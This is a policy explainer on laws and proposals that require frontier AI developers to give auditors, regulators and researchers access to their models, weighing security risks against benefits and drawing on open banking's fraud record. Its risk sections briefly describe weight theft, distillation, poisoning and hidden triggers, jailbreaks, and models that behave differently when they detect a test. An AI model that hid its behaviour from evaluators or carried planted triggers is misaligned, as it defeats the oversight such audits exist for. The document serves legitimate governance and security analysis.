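# Security risks and benefits of mandated external access to frontier AI models

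## Access to frontier models and the security objection

Mandated external access to frontier AI models is access that a law, regulator or court requires a developer to give to someone outside the company. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the best known. These companies keep their strongest models closed. Customers can send questions and receive replies through a chat window or an API (an interface that other software can use), but the model itself stays on servers that the developer controls. Outsiders who want to know whether the model is dangerous have to rely on those replies and on what the developer chooses to publish.

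Laws and proposed laws would require developers to give outsiders more access to their models, and developers object that this would endanger security. Access and security do conflict. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, states that, leaving resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

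### What a developer would open

The weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, are the most sensitive item. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take the copy back. An ordinary user sees only outputs, such as text or code.

Internal signals fall between a model's weights and its outputs. Before producing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A simple conversion turns logits into log-probabilities. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes from an input. Gradients show how the result would change if a weight or an input changed slightly. Many models also write out their intermediate reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, of which customers may get only a summary.

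An outsider might also ask for things that are not part of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists training data summaries, system logs, records of computing use, incident reports, board minutes and interviews with staff. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this outside-the-box access. It helps an auditor decide what to test for, such as particular biases when an unrepresentative group of people wrote the training examples. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break into a computer also needs access to some of the test infrastructure, meaning the servers, accounts and software tools that let a model run code or reach a network.

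Evaluators often also ask for a reduced-safeguard model, a version with refusals or misuse filters switched off. When a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, evaluators cannot tell whether it is capable of explaining it.

Three terms describe how much access an outsider has to a model. The first, black-box access, means sending inputs and reading outputs. An evaluator with this access could send a model several hundred requests for help with a cyberattack and grade the replies. Such testing can prove that a failure exists, but there are too many possible inputs for sampling to prove that no failures remain.

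Grey-box access adds some internal signals or functions, such as log-probabilities or fine-tuning (further training on the outsider's own examples). Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a hazardous question once in a thousand tries. A tester with black-box access may need thousands of attempts to see that answer, whereas a tester with log-probabilities can estimate its chance directly. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

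White-box access gives an auditor access to all of a model's internals, including its weights, activations and gradients. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing for sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to users. An auditor could train a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the auditor has better evidence that the model will not pander on politics than many sample conversations could provide.

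White-box access does not require handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the outsider's code runs on the developer's machines. In their comparison, this arrangement permits every white-box test they list and prevents only copying the parameters. Much of the later argument about security depends on whether such an arrangement can be built and whether it would keep the weights secure.

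### Three levels of access

Until recently, there was no common scale for external access to frontier models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to provide a common scale in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separated access to the model, information about it, and time to test it, which people often treat as one thing.

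Charnock and colleagues grade model access, information and time on separate scales. Model access ranges from none before release, through black-box and grey-box, to white-box. Information ranges from minimal, through substantial, to comprehensive, and they grade it separately for training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safety measures. Time ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. They combine the scales into three access levels, each including everything in the level below.

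| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries, versions from different points in training, versions without safety training, chain of thought, filters on or off | Mostly minimal: topics in and out of the training data, system prompt, bare statements about internal tests, a list of safeguards with some performance figures | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, control over sampling, responses of safety filters | Substantial: tool and data configurations, sampling settings, detailed test methods | At least 20 business days |
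| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, logits, fine-tuning with a custom training objective, the filters themselves | Comprehensive: breakdown of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the Code: current best practice, the state of the art, and methods beyond it. In practice, external evaluators have had less time than even the lowest level calls for. Those evaluating Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

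The levels measure how much an evaluator can see, which doesn't quite match how much harm a leak could do. AL1 already includes a model without safety training, which would be more useful to someone who wanted help with a cyberattack than the log-probabilities that come with AL2. A company could also choose a different level on each scale, for instance by giving deep access to the model while withholding its documents.

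Pressure for deeper levels of access is growing. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* summarises a May 2026 event where participants said that testing through an API is no longer enough for advanced models. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so evaluators may need the raw chain of thought or the model's internal representations to assess them accurately.

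### Who gets access, and who decides

An auditor checks a developer's safety claims against evidence the public cannot see. Brundage and colleagues envisage this role being filled by private firms and non-profits with no financial stake in the company they examine. A regulator, which is a public authority with legal powers, may want a permanent presence at the developer. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report, cites one suggestion that AI oversight copy the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places a team inside every major bank in the city.

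Academic researchers have less uniform needs. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, interviewed AI researchers and reviewed earlier studies. They found that limits on access often hold research back, but that the access required varies greatly by research area. They propose structured access, a controlled channel that gives each project the minimum access it needs and never hands over a copy of the model. A competitor, by contrast, wants the model's outputs, functions or data for its own product, and it gains from the same knowledge that the developer wants to protect.

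Brundage and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues both raise the risk that an auditor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Government testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute have depended on developers' consent to test their models. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute might not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

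In practice, voluntary access differs from mandated access because a developer can withdraw it or attach terms to it. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The chief executives of both companies had said that they would welcome evaluators inside their offices. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that listed conditions in response. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that AI companies had agreed to appoint external safety auditors by the end of the month. Auditors have become central to plans for reining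 in frontier AI, but the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

In the United States the two kinds of access are hard to tell apart, because a developer has little freedom to refuse a request from a government that has shown it can block a release. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that lets the federal government vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release and calls participation voluntary. Later that month, two weeks after the Commerce Department had effectively banned Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, OpenAI agreed to the administration's request to limit a new model to customers the government had approved.

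Evidence from voluntary access schemes may not fully apply to mandated ones. In a voluntary scheme, the developer picks outsiders it trusts and can stop when it becomes uneasy, which may partly explain a clean security record. A mandate removes that choice, but it can also impose duties of secrecy on outsiders, with penalties that a private contract could not match.

### The objection at full strength

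Developers argue that mandated access makes it more likely that a model will be stolen, which nobody can undo. A company can guard its own servers and vet its own staff, but every outside organisation adds laptops, passwords and people whom the company did not hire and cannot dismiss. An evaluator that serves several developers may have access to several frontier models, which makes even a small organisation an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. Useful audits need deep access, so a law that requires them also requires the riskier kind of access. The public would suffer much of the harm from a leak, since thieves could remove the safeguards from a stolen model and use it for cyberattacks or weapons development.

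Advocates of access concede much of the security objection. Brundage and colleagues want deep audits, but they write that the necessary access could expose "national security-critical assets to leaks, theft, or sabotage". NTIA warned in 2024 that outsiders' access can jeopardise both trade secrets and developers' controls against misuse. A rival who learns a training recipe costs the developer money, whereas a criminal who learns how to switch off a safety filter endangers other people. Developers use the word "security" for both, but a rule-maker might reasonably accept more commercial harm to developers than danger to other people.

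The most detailed statement of the risks comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and on consultations with 39 experts in all, some of them from frontier developers. Google supported the project, though the report carries the usual disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's. It sets out seven categories of risk:

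- Model theft: an adversary obtains a working copy, either by carrying off the weights or by distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers.
- Capability reconstruction: an adversary learns enough about the training methods and data to build something similar.
- Model manipulation: an adversary changes the model itself, for example by poisoning its training data or planting a hidden trigger, and the change affects every later user.
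- Jailbreak or safety bypass: an adversary finds inputs that get around the safeguards of a model that is otherwise unchanged.
- Accidental exposure: someone releases sensitive material by mistake.
- Credential compromise: an adversary steals an outsider's login and uses it to go further.
- Access persistence: an account stays open after the evaluation has ended, and an adversary uses it.

Weaponisation, the use of a model's capabilities to do real harm, appears separately as a possible outcome. A matrix then rates the risks for each type of access.

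Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats on this list are hypothetical and that the real cases illustrating the categories do not necessarily involve third-party evaluation. One case concerns login tokens that hackers took from a sales chatbot. Meta's LLaMA model is a closer example, because the company had sent it to approved outside researchers before the weights appeared on a public file-sharing network in 2023. The report does not cover access by government regulators and law enforcement, which is one of the main forms that a mandate could take. Its authors do not treat the risks as a reason to refuse access. They reject a blanket restriction and call for protections matched to each kind of evaluation.

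### Five claims to test

The seven categories mix methods, accidents and motives, so they are hard to compare with a record of events. The objection is easier to test as five claims about what will happen if outsiders are given access. Each claim should be measured against the risk developers already face from thieves and careless staff. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because developers regularly recruit from one another. A lack of known cases is also weak evidence that none occurred, because, as Hurel and colleagues note, no comprehensive system exists for publicly reporting incidents with frontier models. It is stronger evidence where someone had a duty to report them.

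One claim is that outsiders will steal the model. A documented case of an evaluator, official or researcher stealing weights would support it directly. So would an experiment that rebuilt a useful part of a model from an audit interface's outputs. Log-probabilities, for instance, can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. Such a result would be stronger evidence the closer it brought a thief to a working copy. A long record of outsiders having access to comparable secrets without stealing them would be evidence against the claim. Experience with black-box testing would be weak evidence about white-box access, which gives outsiders far more to steal.

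Outsiders may be honest and still be hacked. A break-in at an evaluator, contractor or agency would support this objection if the attacker obtained a model, a usable login or confidential findings. If the attacker got nothing because the outsider stored nothing valuable, that would suggest that the risk comes from what outsiders keep and can be avoided by designing access so that they keep nothing valuable. If break-ins at the developers themselves are as frequent and as damaging as those at outsiders, outsiders add less to the total risk than the objection implies.

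Developers also fear that outsiders will misuse or mishandle dangerous capabilities. Charnock and colleagues imagine a malicious evaluator who uses a model without safety training in a cyberattack. An evaluator could also cause harm by accident, if a test meant for a sealed environment reached real computers or a published report revealed a hazardous method. Cases of either kind would support the claim, but they should be counted separately because vetting people addresses misuse and isolating tests addresses accidents. The claim is weaker if external evaluators have run many tests of dangerous capabilities without harming third parties, or if developers' own testers have the same accidents about as often.

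Another objection is that disclosing details such as filter thresholds, system prompts and prompts that have defeated the safeguards before will help attackers. An attack traced back to a disclosed document would be strong evidence for this. Better still would be a controlled comparison of how often attackers succeed with and without the details. A small difference would mean that secrecy was protecting little. Casper and colleagues report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on openly available models and then tried on the closed ones. The risk also depends on whether a detail went to a few evaluators under a duty of confidence or to the public, and whether the developer had time to fix the flaw first.

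Last, attackers could use the access channel itself to break into the developer's systems. Unlike the hacking of an outsider, this risk comes from a weakness in the developer's own systems and would remain however careful the outsider was. An evaluator's interface needs accounts, permissions and connections to machines that run the model, and some tests also need permission to alter the model. An intrusion that began at such an interface and spread to other systems would confirm the concern, as would an attacker finding a forgotten evaluator account that still worked. Evidence against it would be an interface that many outsiders had used heavily for years without attackers getting in through it, or one that had let a developer stop a riskier practice, such as sending out copies of the weights.

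## What laws require developers to open

In the European Union, regulators can demand access to a frontier model itself. The American state laws passed so far mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, without giving the state access to the model. Bills in Congress and in California would place examiners inside the companies or have outside auditors check their models. All of these measures serve regulators and auditors, so a competitor that wants access has to rely on competition law.

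### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission two powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The Commission exercises them through its AI Office.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation that providers have to keep, and any other information it needs to check that they are complying with the Act. A request has to state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. A panel of independent scientists that advises the Commission can also prompt a request if the panel needs the information for its own work. The documentation covers a model's architecture, its number of parameters, how the developer trained it and why it made the main design choices. These details would help a rival or a foreign government build a similar model, though not run the original. Hurel and colleagues call this risk capability reconstruction.

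Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission test a model when the information it has gathered under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance. The Commission can also test a model to investigate "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the Union as a whole, for instance after the scientific panel has raised an alert. This second ground applies only to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train.

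The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code is less useful to a thief than it may sound, because it includes the programs that train and run the model but not the weights. The clause does not mention weights. Its wording is probably broad enough for the Commission to request white-box tests on the developer's own machines, though a company could challenge such a request. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. The Act leaves the practical arrangements, including how the Commission selects those experts, to implementing rules. These rules could greatly affect security if they settle where the tests run and what the experts may take away.

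The obligations on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. A company that refuses access now risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months, which is too short to show whether it can keep the material it receives secure.

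Article 78 of the Act puts duties on those who receive the data. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Everyone involved in applying the Act, including an outside expert, must respect the confidentiality of trade secrets and source code. However, the cybersecurity duty falls on the authorities, and the Act does not define "adequate". An expert who kept test results on a poorly protected laptop might therefore break no specific security rule unless the Commission had written one into the terms of appointment.

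### The dispute over "appropriate" access

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but it does not clearly require them to let anyone else do so. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their models, except in some cases, for example when a model is similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe, or when the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, but Meta refused.

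An evaluator cannot demand anything under the Code. The developer chooses the evaluator and initially decides how deep the access should go, though it must be "appropriate". People disagree about the word because it can reasonably mean appropriate to the test or appropriate to the danger of a leak. An evaluator may argue that a test needs the model's raw chain of thought or its activations. The developer can reply that such access is not appropriate for a small organisation with ordinary office security.

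Charnock and colleagues propose access levels that would settle how deep access must be by tying it to the quality of evaluation the Code expects, but their proposal is not binding. In practice, the AI Office has the most say because it decides whether a signatory has complied with the Code and can use its own powers if it thinks the evaluation was too shallow.

American drafters have run into the same problem. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors. Cybersecurity Dive quoted the sponsors' summary, which said auditors "must be granted sufficient access". "Sufficient" suits evaluators slightly better than "appropriate" because it refers to what the job needs, but someone must still decide whether an audit needs the model's weights.

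### What the states compel

Most American law on frontier AI is modeled on California's SB 53, enacted in 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. The report must describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, so a developer that used none only has to disclose that. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not give the state or auditors a right to test models.

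In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe this approach as one in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Government checking is still weak, and they argue that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. In *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (2026) describes a gap in the reporting rules: it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the threshold for a report, including what the office calls the "OpenAI-Hugging Face attack". Much of what the public knows about recent losses of control over AI comes from companies' voluntary reports.

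Although SB 53 opens little, it requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict the reports on internal use to staff who need to see them and to protect the reports from unauthorised access. Developers can black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Like SB 53, it makes developers disclose information about their models without opening the models to outsiders. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on frontier regulation that centres on safety frameworks that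 companies write and publish. These frameworks carry little security risk because the developer decides what goes into them.

In September 2026 California also passed two laws about auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported. After that date only registered auditors may carry out audits covered by the laws, which are assessments of the controls or systems a company needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California was setting its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. The laws regulate who may audit, so they could eventually let California exclude firms with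 poor security.

### Proposals for deeper access

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Two other relevant proposals are a draft federal bill by Anthropic, which leaked in October, and California's ASSURE Act, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December.

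| Proposal | Stage in December 2026 | Who examines the developer | How the government could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary can block release |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Independent verification organisations | Release requires approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models |
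| Anthropic's draft | Leaked, under revision | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Department must persuade a federal court |
| ASSURE Act | Introduced in California | Evaluators whom the state assigns to the company | State can issue emergency orders |

The SAFE AI Act would require developers to give the most access. Government staff would work inside AI companies and test models before they were deployed, publicly or internally, so they would see models the company had not yet announced. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing body, require companies to keep within limits on how fast capabilities grow. Officials could hardly check compliance without knowing how much computing power and automated research a company puts into its next model, which is some of the most valuable information it has.

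Most of SAFE's provisions would take 18 months to come into force. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. Celeste Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, described its purpose as bringing in "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

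A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, concerns the same kind of information. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would let federal evaluators request a developer's internal figures on how much of its development work AI now does, including work that no human reviewed. Those figures would reveal how fast a company is moving, but stealing them would not give a thief a model or code to run.

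The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, so a developer's wish to release a model would trigger access for testing by independent organisations. Its sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, had backed the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" three months earlier in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act. Under the June draft, auditors would have monitored risk continuously and reported to CAISI at least twice a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. If an auditor found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to stop it. According to the same article, evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which are small but do some of the strongest independent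 work, depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Mandatory auditing would give such evaluators a much stronger position. The revised bill keeps the auditors but sets no binding federal safety standards, so auditors might have no federal standard to judge a model against.

Anthropic's draft would also require outside evaluation. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome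 audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state law and suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

California's proposed ASSURE Act would have the state, not the developer, choose the evaluators. They would work inside any frontier developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Because spending would trigger the requirement, the company would have no break from scrutiny between audits. The bill would also cut the time for reporting a critical incident to 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and would let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to disclose information about an incident. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the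 bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

While Congress debates these bills, the federal government tests models under a voluntary order, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. National security agencies write a classified benchmark for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the threshold and makes the final decision on whether a model has crossed it. The government then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive the model. Because the benchmark is secret and the same official is involved in both setting the threshold and applying it, outsiders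 have no way to catch a mistake.

The government's power to block a release came from export controls, which it used on 12 June to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that this amounted in practice to an order to withdraw the model from the public. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing". This seems a fair description of the developer's position, though a licensing law would at least specify what the government may ask for and give the company something to appeal against.

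A separate accord covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Stan reports that the companies have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for board reviews and for standards on keeping control of their models. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". A company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure.

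Britain has even less leverage, because its AI Security Institute has no legal power to require access. The White House has reportedly asked to test new models before the institute does. If companies agree, the institute would have less time with each model before release, or might receive it only afterwards. This could help security, because fewer organisations would have early access at once, or harm it, because one government would have more control over what the others learn.

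### The recipient's own security

American proposals focus more on evaluators' independence than on their security. Anthropic's draft would forbid fees that depend on the result. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report annually on auditors' independence, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. These rules guard against evaluators who are too close to the developer, whereas the security objection concerns evaluators who are careless, dishonest or easy to hack.

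The FRONTIER Act comes closest to dealing with that problem. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), which covers the July version, describes a new under secretary of commerce who would license and oversee auditors. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, which could include security requirements. If the rules were lax, a firm with no better security than an ordinary consultancy could receive a federal licence to inspect frontier models.

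The July bill would also improve the record of leaks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines critical safety incidents to include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. The definition does not depend on whose computer the thief broke into, so it seems to cover weights stolen through an auditor. It would probably not cover the theft of an auditor's notes on how to defeat a safeguard unless serious harm followed.

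Evaluators who work on the developer's premises don't need to take anything away with them, which removes one opportunity for theft, but the developer would have to admit people it did not choose. Under the SAFE AI Act, these would be federal evaluators. The Trade Secrets Act already makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority. That law deters leaks but does little to prevent hacking. Bauer-Kahan's office does not mention security duties for evaluators in its summary of the ASSURE Act, nor did SAFE's sponsors when they announced their outline.

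Anthropic's draft is the most uneven in what it requires of AI companies and evaluators. Hashim, otherwise a harsh critic, praises its provisions on how AI companies should protect themselves, but it sets no standards for the evaluators those companies would have to give access to. If Bullock is right that evaluators would compete on price, they would have a reason to spend less on security, and the developers who hired them would have to impose their own conditions by contract.

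The executive order has a similar weakness, because the government has published no criteria for choosing the trusted partners, companies that receive some of the most capable models before the public does. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria in consultation with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. It also proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres already work under defence contracts and have secure facilities, so the government would not have to set up new centres.

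## Open banking and account data shared with rivals

Under open banking laws, a bank must let another company, such as a budgeting app, a lender or a rival bank, read a customer's account or make payments from it if the customer agrees. Banks warned that this would put customers' money and data at risk, much as AI developers now warn about mandated access to their models. Britain and the EU introduced their mandates in 2018 and 2019, so there are several years of records to check the banks' warnings against.

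### Screen scraping

Companies used screen scraping to get into customers' bank accounts long before any law required banks to give them access. A customer who wanted to use a budgeting app typed their online banking username and password into the app, whose software then logged in to the bank's website and copied the data from the pages the customer would have seen. Jevglevskaja and Buckley write in *Screen Scraping in Australian Finance* that a company that scrapes for itself typically stores the username and password along with the data. More often, the app pays an aggregator such as Plaid or Yodlee to log in for it. Fewer companies then hold passwords, but a thief who broke into an aggregator could reach far more accounts.

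A company that had a customer's bank password had almost the same access to the account as the customer. An app that needed three months of spending data could also see savings, debts and a home address, and it could move money if the bank required no further check. This access lasted until the customer changed the password, which also cut off every other app that used it.

The bank could not reliably tell the company from the customer, because both logged in with the same details. It might notice thousands of logins from one group of servers, but these could come from a popular app or from a thief with a list of stolen passwords. Blocking them might cut customers off from a service they had chosen. If money later went missing, the bank's records would show only that someone had logged in as the customer.

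Some American banks had helped to create the practice by offering account aggregation under their own brands, because they feared losing customers to competitors that offered it. By 2020, 65 to 85 million American consumers were sharing data through their login details, according to an industry estimate that Jevglevskaja and Buckley cite.

### What replaced it

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) required banks to give licensed companies access to payment accounts. Britain's competition authority also ordered the country's nine largest banks to build a common API, which became UK Open Banking. Connecting a budgeting app now involves six safeguards, each addressing a weakness of scraping.

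A company must register with a financial regulator or obtain a licence before it approaches a bank for account data. It must also describe its security procedures and carry insurance against claims. With scraping, anyone who could persuade customers to type in their passwords could get access without being checked by a regulator.

**Identification.** The company's software presents the bank with a digital certificate that identifies the company. The bank can therefore distinguish the software from the customer and from a thief who has the customer's password.

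The customer consents to a particular service for particular accounts. An app's permission to read a current account does not include permission to make payments from it.

The app usually sends the customer to the bank's own website or app to log in, so it never sees the password. Strong authentication requires the bank to check two of three independent things: something the customer knows, such as a password; has, such as a phone; or is, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the resulting code works only for that amount and recipient, so a criminal who intercepts it cannot redirect the money.

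The bank then gives the app a token, a long string of characters that gives access only to the data the customer agreed to share. A thief who stole it from a budgeting app could not use it to log in as the customer or send money. The customer can cancel one app's token without changing the password or affecting other apps. EU rules also require customers to authenticate again every 180 days (originally 90), so forgotten connections lapse.

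Each request identifies the company that sent it, so the bank has a record of who asked for what and when. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer and can then recover the money from the company if the company was at fault. The bank can also cut off one company and leave the rest connected.

Scraping continued under the new system. Jevglevskaja and Buckley separate it into getting the customer's password, copying data from the customer's pages, and impersonating the customer. EU and UK law ended only the impersonation. Banks had to keep a fallback that let an identified company read the customer's pages if the API failed. A bank could earn an exemption by building an API that met the rules, passed stress tests and was widely used, which gave banks a reason to make this safer channel work. The rules cover only payment accounts, so companies could go on scraping many savings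 and investment accounts.

### The warnings of 2017 to 2019

While EU regulators were writing the detailed security rules in 2017, the European Banking Federation pressed for an outright ban on screen scraping. A coalition of financial technology companies objected that a ban would leave them dependent on interfaces built by the banks they competed with. They worried less about theft than about a bank providing a slow or unreliable interface and citing security as the reason.

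*Ready or Not for PSD2*, a paper by Hacquebord, McArdle and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, predicted that open banking would give criminals more places to attack. Account data would spread to small software companies, many of which had no dedicated security staff. Banks had taught customers to distrust emails asking them to log in, but criminals could use the new apps as a pretext for such requests. Even an app that could not make payments would hold valuable data, since a list of purchases reveals where a person goes and when.

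They also expected faulty interfaces and had already found some. More than 50 banks were putting sensitive details, such as passwords and access keys, in the web addresses their systems used. Encryption hides these addresses in transit, but they can still end up in server logs and browsing histories. One bank had a well-designed API for ordinary account data, but its older API for car dealers exposed clients' details. Academic researchers had also found security flaws in the Financial-grade API, a stricter standard that UK banks planned to use.

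Many of the faulty systems were unrelated to open banking, and two belonged to European central banks. This weakens the assumption that data is safe until it leaves the bank, but it also shows that an institution with a large security budget can easily build a bad interface.

### The fraud record

Britain has the most useful figures because it counts fraud in payments that third parties started. In *Financial Crime within Open Banking Journeys*, Delesalle and Davey (2025) compared the fraud rate for these payments with the rate across the industry in the first half of 2025. Both work for Open Banking Limited, which runs the UK standard. Banks handling over 60% of open banking payments supplied the data voluntarily. About 13 in every 100,000 open banking payments were fraudulent, compared with 45 industry-wide.

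That comparison favours open banking because most of the industry's fraud involves stolen card details used in online shops, whereas open banking payments are bank transfers. For fraud involving transfers, however, Delesalle and Davey divide the industry's cases by all transfers and online card payments together, which makes the industry's rate look lower than it was. The last column of the table shows the same cases divided by the 2.29 billion transfers made through Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system.

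| Fraudulent payments per 100,000, January to June 2025 | Open banking | Industry: transfers and online card payments | Industry: transfers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer tricked into paying | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Criminal pays from the customer's account | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Criminal uses card details online | – | 39 | – |
| Total | 13 | 45 | 11 |

Open banking payments were slightly more likely to be fraudulent than other bank transfers. The gap was similar by value, where fraud made up 0.020% of open banking payments and about 0.017% of other transfers. Both comparisons are inexact because the industry's figures probably include some fraud that began through open banking.

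Fraud has since grown. Delesalle and Davey (2026) report in *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor* that the rate in the first quarter of 2026 was 24 per 100,000 payments, twice the rate a year earlier and about the same as in spring 2024. In 2025, the fraud rate by value was 0.035% for open banking, compared with 0.026% for the industry including cards. Delesalle and Davey suggest that open banking's rate is higher because people use it for larger payments, such as moving savings or making investments.

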